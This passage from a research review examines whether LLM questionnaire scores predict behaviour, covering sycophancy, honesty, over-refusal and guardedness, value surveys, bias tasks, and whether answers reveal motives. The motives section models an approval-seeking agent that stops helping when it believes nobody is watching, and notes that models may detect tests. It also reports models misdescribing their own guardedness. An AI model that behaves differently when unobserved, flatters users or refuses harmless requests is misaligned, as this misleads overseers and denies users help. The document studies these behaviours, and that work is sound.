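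A questionnaire can have this effect without mentioning the behavior. After taking the Big Five Inventory, the models gave in only 17 percent of the time and turned over an average of 13.2 cards in the card game instead of 8.9, but their implicit bias hardly changed.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive average correlation in separate conversations (0.65 and 0.66). Qwen3 235B, the exception in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53 even in the same conversation, so a good result for one model doesn't guarantee a good result for another from the same developer.

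Personas didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried 30 characters, including a former Olympic discus thrower and a youth pastor who likes video games. Self-reports became more consistent across conversations for three quarters of the model and task combinations. But the correlation for sycophancy in separate conversations rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and the one for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. None of the nine models without a clear link gained one.

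This is a limited test of persona prompts, because the researchers chose the characters, such as a discus thrower, for variety and not for their views on risk or deference. Han and colleagues tested the point more directly with an agreeable persona, which also changed self-reports far more reliably than behavior. But in Cho and colleagues' dialogues, judges could often tell which agent had the higher trait setting. Prompted traits may affect how an agent talks without changing what it chooses, so a developer has to decide which of the two a profile is supposed to control.

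### Testing the explanations

The researchers propose that self-reports and behaviour might agree either because the questionnaire primes the behaviour or because a stable state the model acquired in training shapes both. For sycophancy, the evidence for priming is good, because the behaviour changed when the questionnaire was removed.

For honesty, the paper's claim of a stable state rests on an average correlation of 0.53 across conversations. Three models raise this average heavily, with correlations of 0.86, 0.95 and 0.97, while seven of the others are at 0.15 or below. An appendix attributes the surviving link to differences between models, but the paper's regression finds almost no relation between a model's average attitude and its average behaviour (−0.07 standard deviations per standard deviation). The evidence therefore supports a stable link in a few models, but not in LLMs generally.

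Their treatment of implicit bias is harder to defend. They included this task as a negative control, where the questionnaire should not predict behavior in the usual way, because implicit associations are supposed to escape conscious control. In people, stated attitudes and implicit bias usually have a weak positive correlation of 0.15 to 0.25, which occasionally turns negative when people try hard to suppress a bias. The models' correlation was strongly negative, and the researchers counted this as the result the theory predicts, since safety training teaches models to express opposition to bias. But the prediction was unlikely to fail, because a correlation near zero would have passed the negative control and a weak positive one would have matched most people.

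The scoring may produce the negative correlation by itself. Suppose a model rates "categorize without bias" at 6 out of 7 and "go with first intuitions" at 3, and shows the same fairly strong bias in every run. Its behavior matches the first policy poorly and the second well. If the researcher pools the runs for both policies, the correlation between endorsement and matching behavior is close to −1, even though endorsement had no effect on the bias. The data fit this account at least as well as they fit suppression. The models' bias barely changed between the two policies, and models with stronger intentions to avoid bias were no more biased than the others (slope −0.03).

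The decision also affects the paper's main count of 41 significant correlations in the expected direction, out of 77. Eight of those 41 are negative correlations on the implicit-bias task. On the other three tasks, 33 correlations were significant in the expected direction and nine in the wrong one. That is still far more agreement than chance would produce, but it makes the models look less coherent.

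Pooling the two policies creates a similar problem for sycophancy and honesty. The observations for these tasks form two clusters, one per policy, so a high correlation mostly means that a model's behavior fits the policy it endorsed more strongly. Each model therefore contributes closer to one comparison than to 54 separate observations, and the confidence intervals are too narrow. The card game is the exception because self-reports and behavior also vary together within each policy. When the researchers compared each setting's answers under the two policies, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.46 for the card game but fell to −0.02 for sycophancy. The card game result is therefore the best supported of the three positive results, at least within a single conversation, although it looks the least impressive.

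The paper also shows how easily the choice of scale can change a result. Its main table assigns the card game to perceived control and honesty to attitude, while an appendix swaps them. In the card game, behavior correlated at 0.14 with perceived control, 0.02 with attitude and 0.22 with intention, the scale the main text emphasizes. A researcher who names one scale per task in advance can't choose among them after seeing the results.

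To support their theory, the researchers calculated the ratio between how far each questionnaire version shifted the self-reports and how far it shifted the behavior. Ranking the four tasks by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the strength of the correlation in separate conversations. With four tasks, the two rankings would match by chance one time in 24. The match also depends on ignoring the minus sign for implicit bias; including it lowers the rank correlation from 1.0 to −0.2.

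### A questionnaire written for language models

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports that tests of sexism, racism and morality also predict the behavior of LLMs poorly. All these questionnaires came from research on people, so perhaps their items don't describe how language models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this possibility with 300 new items about model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

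The resulting scales were highly reliable, with alphas of 0.93 or more. For the behavioral data, each model answered 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500 replies, and a panel of 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Scale | Meaning of a high score | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and LLM judges | Human ratings and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts and engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
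| Deference | Stays in scope, withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refuses unclear requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The models' self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness. People and LLM judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, so the models differed visibly, but their self-reports didn't reflect those differences. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports put it slightly below the average model on guardedness, while human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above.

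With only 25 models, the result for any single scale is uncertain, and the interval for boldness runs from −0.33 to 0.47. The average correlation of 0.09 is more informative because its interval ends at 0.18, just below the human benchmark for broad traits. Correlations for these items should be higher than that benchmark, since the items describe fairly specific tendencies and the criterion averages over many replies.

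Verbosity is a partial exception. Human ratings of it had a reliability of only 0.31, so the correlation of 0.40 is about 71 percent of the highest value one could expect. But the interval for that correlation includes zero, and self-reported verbosity was almost unrelated to the number of words the models wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

Some of the gap may come from the question format rather than from a difference between what models say and what they do. The questionnaire included short scenarios in which the model chose what it would do. Models that scored high on the rating items for a tendency were no more likely than others to score high on the matching scenarios, with an average correlation of −0.07. If two kinds of self-report correlate so weakly, it is less surprising that neither ratings nor stated intentions predict how a model behaves in a chat with a user.

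The responsiveness results are a reason for caution about LLM judges. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests), and controlling for length and formatting didn't remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against LLM judges would have considered it fairly accurate. FATE-5's main conversation results also come from LLM judges, so human checks of such profiles deserve more weight.

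### Testing a particular agent

A developer with only one agent can't correlate scores with behaviour across agents, but can compare how the agent behaves with and without its profile. For the invented outgoing agent, the developer might choose three tasks: messaging other agents without being required to, raising new topics with users, and volunteering to speak for a group. Several tasks are necessary because a link between profile and behaviour on one task is weak evidence of a link on the others. Before running the tasks, the developer records the expected direction of change for each and the smallest change that would matter.

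The questionnaire and the tasks should be in separate conversations, and no questionnaire answers should remain in the agent's memory. Each task needs many versions, with different colleagues, users and subjects, because repeating one situation shows only how the agent behaves in that situation. Splitting the versions in half and correlating the two sets of results across several profile settings gives an estimate of the behaviour's reliability. If the agent will interact with people, human raters should judge at least some of its replies.

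An experiment like this needs fewer runs than a correlation study because a prompt can shift a trait score by much more than people normally differ. Suppose the profile raises extraversion scores by four human standard deviations. If the human correlation of 0.20 also described the profile's effect, the behavior should change by 0.8 standard deviations. Comparing 25 independent runs with the profile to 25 without it gives the developer about an 80 percent chance of detecting that change. If the questionnaire scores shift this much but the behavior stays the same, the developer has changed only how the agent describes itself.

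For sycophancy, a questionnaire saves very little money compared with observing the behavior directly. In one study, testing 11 models on four tasks took about 103,000 calls and cost roughly $200, with free access to two of the models. At that average price, one run of the complete sycophancy test, which asks 52 dilemmas twice each, costs about 20 cents.

A questionnaire may not predict behavior better than direct observation either. In the earlier example of many agents, behavior in one situation correlates at 0.15 with behavior in another, and the trait score correlates at 0.20 with behavior in each. The trait score then correlates at 0.49 with an agent's average behavior over 50 new situations. Observing the agent in just two situations gives a correlation of 0.48, and observing it in five gives 0.65. In this example, a questionnaire that works as well as a good human one therefore predicts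 about as well as two observations, and most of the questionnaires tested on LLMs so far have done worse.

Self-reports would be more valuable for behavior that is rare, expensive or dangerous to provoke, such as how an agent handles a large sum of real money. The developer can't check those predictions directly, so the next best evidence is that the same questionnaire correctly predicted a series of smaller decisions the agent made in separate conversations.

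## What value questionnaires show about an agent's values

Many high-stakes decisions involve a trade-off between two good things, such as a user's freedom and safety. Psychologists study the priorities behind such decisions as values, which are broad goals that people pursue across many situations. A value questionnaire turns these priorities into scores, which researchers can compare with human norms.

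### Ten values in a circle

Most value tests of LLMs rely on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) traces all values to three requirements of human life: biological needs, coordination with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups. An LLM has no biological needs, so this account of the origin of values doesn't apply to it. But the theory also describes which goals conflict, and that part could apply to any agent that has to choose.

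The theory arranges ten values in a circle. An action can often serve two neighboring values, while pursuing one value makes it harder to pursue the one opposite it. Someone who travels alone to an unfamiliar country serves both self-direction and stimulation, but gives up some security.

| Group | Values and their goals | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) | Conservation |
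| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power (control over people and resources) | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint that avoids upsetting others), tradition (respect for customs) | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to you), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |

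Hedonism, the tenth value, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. A newer version of the theory divides the circle more finely, into 19 values.

In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), respondents read descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them, usually from 1 to 6. The descriptions don't name the values they measure. For example, the hedonism items include "It is important to her to have a good time." The PVQ-40 has 40 of these portraits, and the newer PVQ-RR has 57. The scales are short, so single scores are imprecise. In people, the ten PVQ-40 scales have an average alpha of 0.64, which gives a T-score a standard error of 6 points.

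### Centering the scores

Some respondents say that almost everybody is like them, and others say that hardly anybody is. Researchers remove this difference by centering the scores on each respondent's own mean:

centered score = value score − mean of all the respondent's answers

Here are two invented agents and four of the values, treated for simplicity as the whole test:

| Value | Agent A, raw | Agent B, raw | Both agents, centered |
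|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| Self-direction | 5.0 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Security | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Power | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

Agent A's higher raw score for power doesn't show that it cares more about power than agent B does, because agent A gave higher answers to everything and both agents put power equally far below their other values. Centering, which subtracts each agent's average answer from its scores, makes sense for values because, as Schwartz points out, how values relate to behavior depends on the trade-off between those that favor an action and those that oppose it.

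Centering also helps with response bias. Every portrait describes a person who holds the value, so the PVQ has no reverse-keyed items to balance a tendency to agree. In the formula of Meyer and colleagues, this tendency adds the same amount to every answer and therefore to the respondent's mean, so subtracting the mean removes it. Centering can't remove social desirability bias, because that bias raises benevolence more than power.

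Centering the scores erases any real difference between an agent that holds all ten values strongly and one that holds none of them. It also makes the scores add up to zero, so raising one lowers the others. Ten unrelated values with equal spread would correlate with one another at −0.11 after centering, so a slightly negative correlation between opposite values is weak evidence that they conflict.

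### The same ranking or the same correlations

A group of agents can match people's values in two ways. Its average scores can rank the values in the same order, or its scores can show the same pattern of correlations, where agents who score higher on one value tend to score higher on neighboring values and lower on opposite ones. Three hundred identical agents with the average human profile would match the ranking perfectly but show no correlations.

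*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of match on GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models. Each model answered the PVQ-RR 300 times under each of five prompts, at two temperatures. The human data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

Many combinations of model and prompt ranked values much as people do, with a rank correlation above 0.8, but the correlation was very low for GPT-4 with the plain questionnaire.

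The researchers compared the correlations using multidimensional scaling, which places strongly correlated values close together on a map. On the human map, the values form a rough circle. The researchers then aligned each model's map with the human one and added up the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps, so a total of zero means a perfect match.

| Prompt | What it adds to the questionnaire | Distance from the human map (range over models and temperatures) |
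|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Names | A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Generated persona | A two- or three-sentence character the model wrote | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value Anchor | One value the person holds, such as obeying all rules and laws | 0.10–0.23 |

The Value Anchor prompt names only one of the 19 values, so the model has to fill in the other 18. Rozen and colleagues found that models scored the named value highest, its neighbors slightly lower and the opposite values lowest, roughly along a cosine curve. This pattern is enough to produce the circle. If the scores follow a cosine exactly and the prompts cover the circle evenly, two values separated by an angle d correlate at cos d. The correlation is 0.95 for neighbors among 19 evenly spaced values, zero for values at a right angle and −1 for opposites.

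So the map looks human-like because the researchers spread their prompts around the circle and the models knew which values people tend to hold together. Geng and colleagues found something similar for personality traits. This knowledge is about people in general, so it is little evidence of the priorities of a model that has no such prompt.

Rozen and colleagues conclude from the poor results with the basic prompt that LLMs can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities. The evidence for this is mixed. Some models answered questions about the same value inconsistently, which counts against coherence. Others gave almost the same answers every time. This leaves no correlations to analyze, but a person with firm priorities would also give almost the same answers when retaking the test.

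Schwartz's ten values may also miss some ways in which models differ. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived value factors from LLM-generated text. Its social responsibility factor correlated at 0.65 with Schwartz's benevolence, but its rationality factor correlated below 0.5 with all ten values.

### From a value profile to choices

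In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tested whether value prompts affect behavior. They gave seven models prompts such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a short definition of the value. The models then took the PVQ-40 and five other tests. For each test, the researchers correlated the results with the ten values and compared the pattern with published human results.

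The patterns agreed best for a game in which the player divides money between itself and charity, with an average correlation of 0.78 over the models. The averages were 0.73 for everyday behavior, 0.64 for Big Five traits, 0.45 for choice of charitable causes and 0.39 for helpfulness. In the charity game, the values that go with generosity in people mostly went with generosity in the simulated players too.

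Of the five tests, only the charity game sets up a financial trade-off. In most of the others, the model describes what it would do or usually does. The value prompt also precedes both the PVQ and the other test, so the model's answers to the two can agree because they both follow the prompt. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal states, and their results fit the narrower purpose of simulating people.

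Yehudai and colleagues also tested an approach relevant to developers who want to put a target test profile directly into a prompt. When they replaced the description of the value with a completed PVQ, average agreement with people fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Models differed widely in how well they could infer conduct from the questionnaire answers, with GPT-OSS-120B still reaching 0.68 and Qwen3 235B only 0.17.

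A model can also get the direction of an effect right but exaggerate its size, and comparing patterns won't reveal this. In a case study in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026), GPT-4o played a tired IT professional deciding how to spend the evening. With self-direction set to 0.9, the agent went to the gym almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and 93 percent of the time when hedonism was 0.6. This is only one scenario, but it suggests that the strongest value in a profile can override the others.

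### Three readings of a value score

Suppose an assistant without a persona has a centered benevolence score of +1.0. The score might show what the assistant says it values, what its developer trained it to say, or what guides its choices when values conflict. All three interpretations can be true of the same assistant, but each needs different evidence.

A value questionnaire is evidence of what an agent says it values, provided its answers stay consistent when the wording and setting change. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models the PVQ-40 in English and Chinese, and each model's two profiles correlated at 0.95 or more. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a harder check that places each question in 625 different situations. Questionnaire answers can also be checked against open-ended ones, and Ye and colleagues report that the values in the two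 often differ.

To show that a value profile reflects what the developer trained the model to say, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that training. Rozen and colleagues suggest testing successive versions of a model, since they can't tell whether value profiles come from the original training text or from later tuning. A profile that resembles a company's public principles isn't sufficient evidence, because people also praise kindness more than dominance in their writing.

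Finding out what guides an agent's choices requires situations where it can serve one value only by compromising another. Its choices show whether the questionnaire's ranking of its values is reflected at all in what it does, but they don't reveal the motive behind a value.

### Stated values and everyday dilemmas

Huang and colleagues built such situations from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. In one, a separated parent is upset that the other parent will take their son to a new partner's house. Each question offers four actions, each expressing a different value. The ten models answered up to 15,000 questions, while 47 people answered about 110 each.

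The models' stated values correlated only weakly with the values they chose (0.32), and the correlation for people was only slightly higher (0.41). Both correlations are across ten values, which makes them very uncertain (the 95 percent interval for 0.32 is roughly −0.4 to 0.8), so they don't show that people act on their values more than models do.

Gemini stood out on the questionnaire but not in the dilemmas. Its questionnaire profile had an average correlation of 0.70 with those of the other models, while all the remaining pairs correlated above 0.85. In the dilemmas, every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00. A developer who picked or avoided Gemini because of its PVQ profile would have seen almost no difference in the overall mix of values its choices reflected.

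Huang and colleagues attribute this uniformity to alignment training, the tuning that makes models follow their developers' standards, but they tested no models without it. The average choices of the 47 people also correlated at 0.99 with those of the models, and alignment training can't have produced the people's choices. Some of the actions may just be better advice. For example, proposing a calm talk about the earlier agreement may appeal to respondents with very different values. If so, the choices show less about priorities than the labels suggest.

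Individual people varied much more, with correlations between pairs of people ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that spread is noise, because each person answered few questions and gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69 percent of the time.

Instructions strongly affected which actions the models chose. When four of the models had to pick the action that best fit a named value, they were right 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When they had to act as a person who holds the value, each model's accuracy fell by an average of 3.9 points or less. Huang and colleagues call this drop "role-play resistance", but a person who values achievement doesn't choose achievement every time, so some of the drop may be realistic. The test is also easy for a value profile to pass, because two of the four models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, had written the actions to express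 the named values.

### Sexism, racism and morality in 17 models

For some attitudes, the gap between what an agent says and what it does could cause serious harm. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025, EACL 2026), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for people. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory covers hostile sexism and benevolent sexism, which portrays women as pure but in need of protection. The Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale measures a form of prejudice against Black people. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks about care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity.

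The researchers first changed the prompt in three ways and counted how many answers stayed the same. The table averages their figures over the 17 models.

| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Answer options in reverse order | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Question mark instead of colon at the end | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Jung and colleagues call the overall reliability moderate. They accept the result for reworded items because 144 people who took both versions also changed many answers, and most models stayed within the human range. Reversing the order of the options doesn't change their meaning and has little or no effect on people, so reliability on that test should be close to 1. But Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28 percent of its answers on the racism scale when the options were reversed.

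Jung and colleagues also checked whether the scores relate to each other as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, benevolent sexism with respect for authority at 0.43, and hostile sexism with fairness at −0.37. All three correlations have the expected sign, which Jung and colleagues take as confirmation. But with only 17 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for even the strongest runs from about zero to 0.78. A habit of choosing high answers couldn't produce the negative correlation, but it could also produce the one with authority, because high answers raise the score on all six authority items and on eight of the eleven benevolent sexism items.

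The last step compared the scores with behavior in realistic tasks. Centaur, a model trained on psychological experiments, didn't follow the task instructions well enough, which left 16 models.

- **Sexism:** The models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women, and software counted stereotypical words.
- **Racism:** White and Black users asked where to live in ten US cities. The score was the gap in income, employment and similar measures between the neighborhoods the models recommended to each group.
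- **Morality:** The models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which side the advice took. It agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

None of the tests predicted the matching behavior. The correlations were negative or weakly positive for the moral foundations and negative for sexism and racism, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the tasks. Larger models within a family tended to score as less racist on the questionnaire but to give more unequal housing advice. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap in housing advice grew from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest.

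The housing result is the most convincing. Models differed widely, and repeated runs of the same model differed little, so noise in the task can't explain why the questionnaire failed. The task and the questionnaire may not measure quite the same thing, though. The questionnaire asks whether Black people try hard enough, and a model could answer that they do and still steer Black users towards poorer areas because it associates those areas with Black people. The harm to the user is the same, and a low racism score doesn't rule it out.

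The letters are weaker evidence because the list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". "Her" is the female equivalent of both "him" and "his", so letters about women contain more of the listed words for purely grammatical reasons.

For the moral foundations, 16 models are too few to rule out a positive link as modest as the one between people's broad traits and their individual actions.

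Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger trained safeguards that a request for a letter doesn't. If so, the scores mostly show what developers trained the models to say. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't compare models before and after safety training. Evidence that this training lowered the racism score but left the housing gap unchanged would make the explanation much stronger.

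### Making values conflict

An agent can endorse benevolence and self-direction equally on a questionnaire because it rates each portrait separately. *STONIC* (2026) proposes a more direct test of whether such ratings match the agent's choices. The model first rates statements separately, then chooses between the same statements, with their order balanced. Because the wording stays the same, a mismatch can't be due to the ratings and choices covering different subjects. The model is still only choosing between statements, so a developer also needs to see what the agent does when a user's request brings these values into conflict.

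*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses written dilemmas with two options and forbids the model to compromise. An LLM judge then scores the answer on Schwartz's ten values. The ban forces a choice that shows the model's preference, but it also rules out responses a good assistant might normally give, such as asking a question or finding a solution that serves both values. A developer should run the same dilemmas with and without the ban. If the agent nearly always finds a compromise when allowed to, its forced choices matter mainly for the few cases where no compromise exists.

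### Normal is not the same as desirable

Human norms describe how people answered a test, not how anyone should answer it. On the racism scale, for example, an agent with a T-score of 50 would be as prejudiced as the average person in the reference sample. Researchers who simulate a public opinion survey may need agents like that, because a simulated public without prejudice would give misleading predictions, but nobody should calibrate a housing assistant to the same score.

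An agent can have unusual T-scores on Schwartz's values without having a defect. This is easy to miss because the human ranking looks reasonable. People generally put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. But an agent that manages a company's passwords should probably value security more than most people do, and an agent that can act on thousands of accounts at once should perhaps care less about power than almost anyone.

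People's choices in the Reddit dilemmas also differed widely, so an assistant that always follows the average will regularly give advice that conflicts with the user's priorities. Developers can't use a norm table to decide whether the assistant should adapt to the user, which is an ethical and practical question. The table only shows how far a chosen target is from what is common, so developers have to justify the target by the agent's job and the people it affects.

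## How far answers reveal motives

An assistant can score high for benevolence on a value questionnaire for several reasons, and the score doesn't show which one applies. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Data identify a cause only if the other possible causes would have produced different data. Adding more items of the same kind makes the score more precise but doesn't rule out any of the causes. To do that, a researcher has to find situations in which the causes would lead to different answers or actions.

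### One answer, four causes

Suppose an invented agent marks "very accurate" for "I like to help others". At least four causes could produce this answer:

- **A weight on others' welfare:** when the agent decides what to do, a benefit to someone else counts in favor of an action.
- **Approval seeking:** the agent picks whatever it expects people to approve of.
- **Imitation of a character:** a prompt or earlier training has set up a kind character, and the agent answers as that character would.
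- **A habit of agreeing:** the agent agrees with most statements.

The table shows the results to expect from each cause in four further tests, assuming that only one cause is at work and that an agent that gives weight to others' welfare describes itself accurately. In the unfamiliar test, the agent chooses between two actions in situations that don't appear in any published questionnaire.

| Cause | Reversed item ("Helping people bores me") | Unfamiliar test | Costly choice with an observer | Choice the agent thinks nobody sees |
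|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on others' welfare | Disagrees | Picks the helpful action | Helps if the benefit is large enough | Helps as before |
| Approval seeking | Disagrees | Picks the helpful action if it can tell that people would approve | Helps if the approval is worth the cost | Stops helping |
| Imitation of a kind character | Disagrees | Picks what the character would do | Helps if the character would | Helps if the character would |
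| Habit of agreeing | Agrees | Has no preference for the helpful action | Has no preference, but may say yes to a direct request | Same as with an observer |

The reversed item distinguishes the habit of agreeing from the other causes, and the unobserved choice distinguishes seeking approval from giving weight to others' welfare. None of the four tests distinguishes an agent that cares about others from one that plays a consistently kind character.

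A simple decision rule shows why a costly choice isn't enough to detect approval seeking. Suppose the agent helps whenever

w × b + a × p > c

where b is the benefit to the other person, c is the cost to the agent, and p is the probability, in the agent's estimate, that someone is watching. The weight on others' welfare is w, and a is the value of approval. One agent has w = 0.5 and a = 0, and another has w = 0 and a = 5. With a benefit of 10, a cost of 4 and a certain observer, the left side is 5 for both agents, so both help. If they are certain that nobody is watching, it stays at 5 for the agent that cares about welfare and falls to 0 for the approval seeker.

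The result depends on what the agent believes, which the researcher doesn't control. If the approval seeker still thinks there is a 90 percent chance of an observer, the left side is 4.5 and the agent helps. Salecha and colleagues found that several models could recognize a personality survey from five items, and a model that recognizes a questionnaire might also recognize a staged private choice.

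Varying the benefit can also separate these two agents. If the benefit doubles to 20, the agent that cares about welfare will give up as much as 10 to provide it, while the approval seeker will still give up at most 5. But this fails if people approve more of bigger favors, because the approval seeker's limit then rises too.

If the imitated character has a w of 0.5, the imitating agent makes the same choices as the agent that cares about welfare at every benefit, cost and level of observation. A researcher can then tell them apart only by changing the character. If a system prompt created the character, removing the prompt is a good test. Khadangi and colleagues did something similar in their therapy-style experiment. Changing only the interviewer's manner lowered the models' average anxiety score from about 13 to almost zero, which fits a role set up by the conversation much better than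 a lasting state.

If training created the character, a researcher can't remove it by deleting a prompt. The researcher can instead ask the assistant to play a selfish character and see whether it still protects a real user's interests. If it does, its kindness doesn't depend on the role in the prompt. But a kind character created by training might also behave this way, so the test can't show whether the assistant is kind or is playing a kind character.

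### Passing the bias check by training

A response-bias estimate of zero doesn't support the motive, as the FATE-5 training shows. Cho and colleagues derive the target answers in that training from the scoring key. As the trait target rises, the answer to a forward-keyed item goes up by exactly as much as the answer to a reverse-keyed item goes down. Before rounding, the two answers therefore always average 3, the midpoint of the five-point scale, so the bias estimate is zero at every target. Rounding can change the result only if an answer falls exactly halfway between two options.

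A model that has learned this rule will agree that it likes to help and disagree that helping bores it, because someone entered a high number for agreeableness. In the survey training, nobody needs help and the model gives up nothing by helping. Its opposite answers to the two statements rule out a habit of agreeing, but an approval seeker, an imitator or a model that knows the scoring key could give the same answers.

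The survey training also made FATE-5's traits recognizable in conversation. This doesn't show that a motive lies behind both the answers and the conversation, because the model may have learned from the survey items what kind of speaker the target numbers describe, and then talked like that speaker. An agent that cares about others and a good imitation of one could sound the same in conversation.

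### Implicit motives in people

People have motives, but questionnaires may not measure them well either. *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (Smith, 2009) describes how research on the need for achievement encountered this problem in the 1950s. David McClelland and his colleagues scored the need from stories that people wrote about pictures. They wanted to show that it worked like an animal drive, helping a person learn as hunger helps a rat learn a maze. People's self-reported desire for achievement did not aid learning in the same way. A 1955 study found that the story scores and self-reports were uncorrelated and were associated with different behavior. Its researchers proposed calling the need "n Achievement" and the valuing of achievement "v Achievement".

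McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger developed the distinction between self-attributed motives, which people ascribe to themselves, and implicit motives, which work without the person's awareness, in a 1989 paper. Thrash and Elliot (2002) note that both kinds deserve to be called motives because they energize and direct behavior, but that McClelland and his colleagues considered them independent of each other.

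*Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 167 correlations from 56 samples with 6,151 people. The implicit measures were mostly picture-story tests, scored with coding rules that researchers had developed by arousing a motive in experiments. The explicit measures were self-reports of motives, values or goals.

| Motive | Average correlation | 95 percent interval |
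|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Affiliation | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Power | 0.04 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| All three | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

If the correlation is 0.13 and scores are normally distributed, then in a random pair of people, the one who reports the stronger motive also has the higher story score about 54 percent of the time. Köllner and Schultheiss expected the correlation to be lowest for power, because people may hide a wish for power on a questionnaire. It was lowest for power, but the intervals overlap too much to confirm that the correlation differs between motives.

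A low correlation doesn't prove that people have two separate sets of motives. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* notes that unreliable measures can also hide a real relationship. But unreliability would have to be extreme to explain a correlation as low as 0.13. With invented reliabilities of 0.5 for the stories and 0.8 for the questionnaire, two measures of the same motive would still correlate at about 0.63. Some of the remaining gap may arise because writing a story and rating a statement are very different tasks.

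The human norms of a motive questionnaire cover self-attributed motives, the ones people say they have. An agent that matches these norms describes its motives as people describe theirs, but even in people, such descriptions are only weakly related to the motives inferred from the stories they tell.

Giving the picture-story test to a language model wouldn't solve the problem. The coding rules are meaningful for people because researchers aroused a motive in people and saw how their stories changed. A language model can write a story full of ambition because its training text contains many such stories. Before inferring a motive from that story, a researcher would need to strengthen the motive in the model by some independent means and check that its stories change as people's do.

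### What counts as a motive

Some causes remain indistinguishable, and whether that matters depends on what a motive is. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. For example, one law might connect volunteering to the wish to help, and another might connect that wish to distress at someone else's injury. The more of these laws hold, the stronger the case that a score measures the wish to help.

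Language models pose a problem for this account. They have learned which traits and actions go together in people, so a model that plays a kind character can reproduce much of the human network. A defender of Cronbach and Meehl can reply that a network for agents also needs laws about agents. One such law might predict that an agent keeps helping after the developer removes the persona prompt. An agent that was imitating a prompted character would violate that law, even if its correlations closely matched those found in people.

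In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden reject the network account. They argue instead that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores. Their example is thunder and lightning, which almost always occur together because one electrical discharge causes both. A device that detects thunder can help predict lightning, but it doesn't measure lightning. Similarly, agents that care about others might also tend to seek approval because their developers trained them in similar ways. A score caused by approval seeking would still not measure care for others, even if the two traits correlated almost perfectly.

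The obvious objection to Borsboom and colleagues' definition is that nobody can observe an attribute such as kindness directly, so researchers can show that it exists and causes the scores only by collecting the kind of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl asked for. Borsboom and colleagues' best reply is that this confuses what validity is with how researchers find out about it. Their definition is also more practical for agents than for people, since a researcher can change a model's internal state and see whether the answers change.

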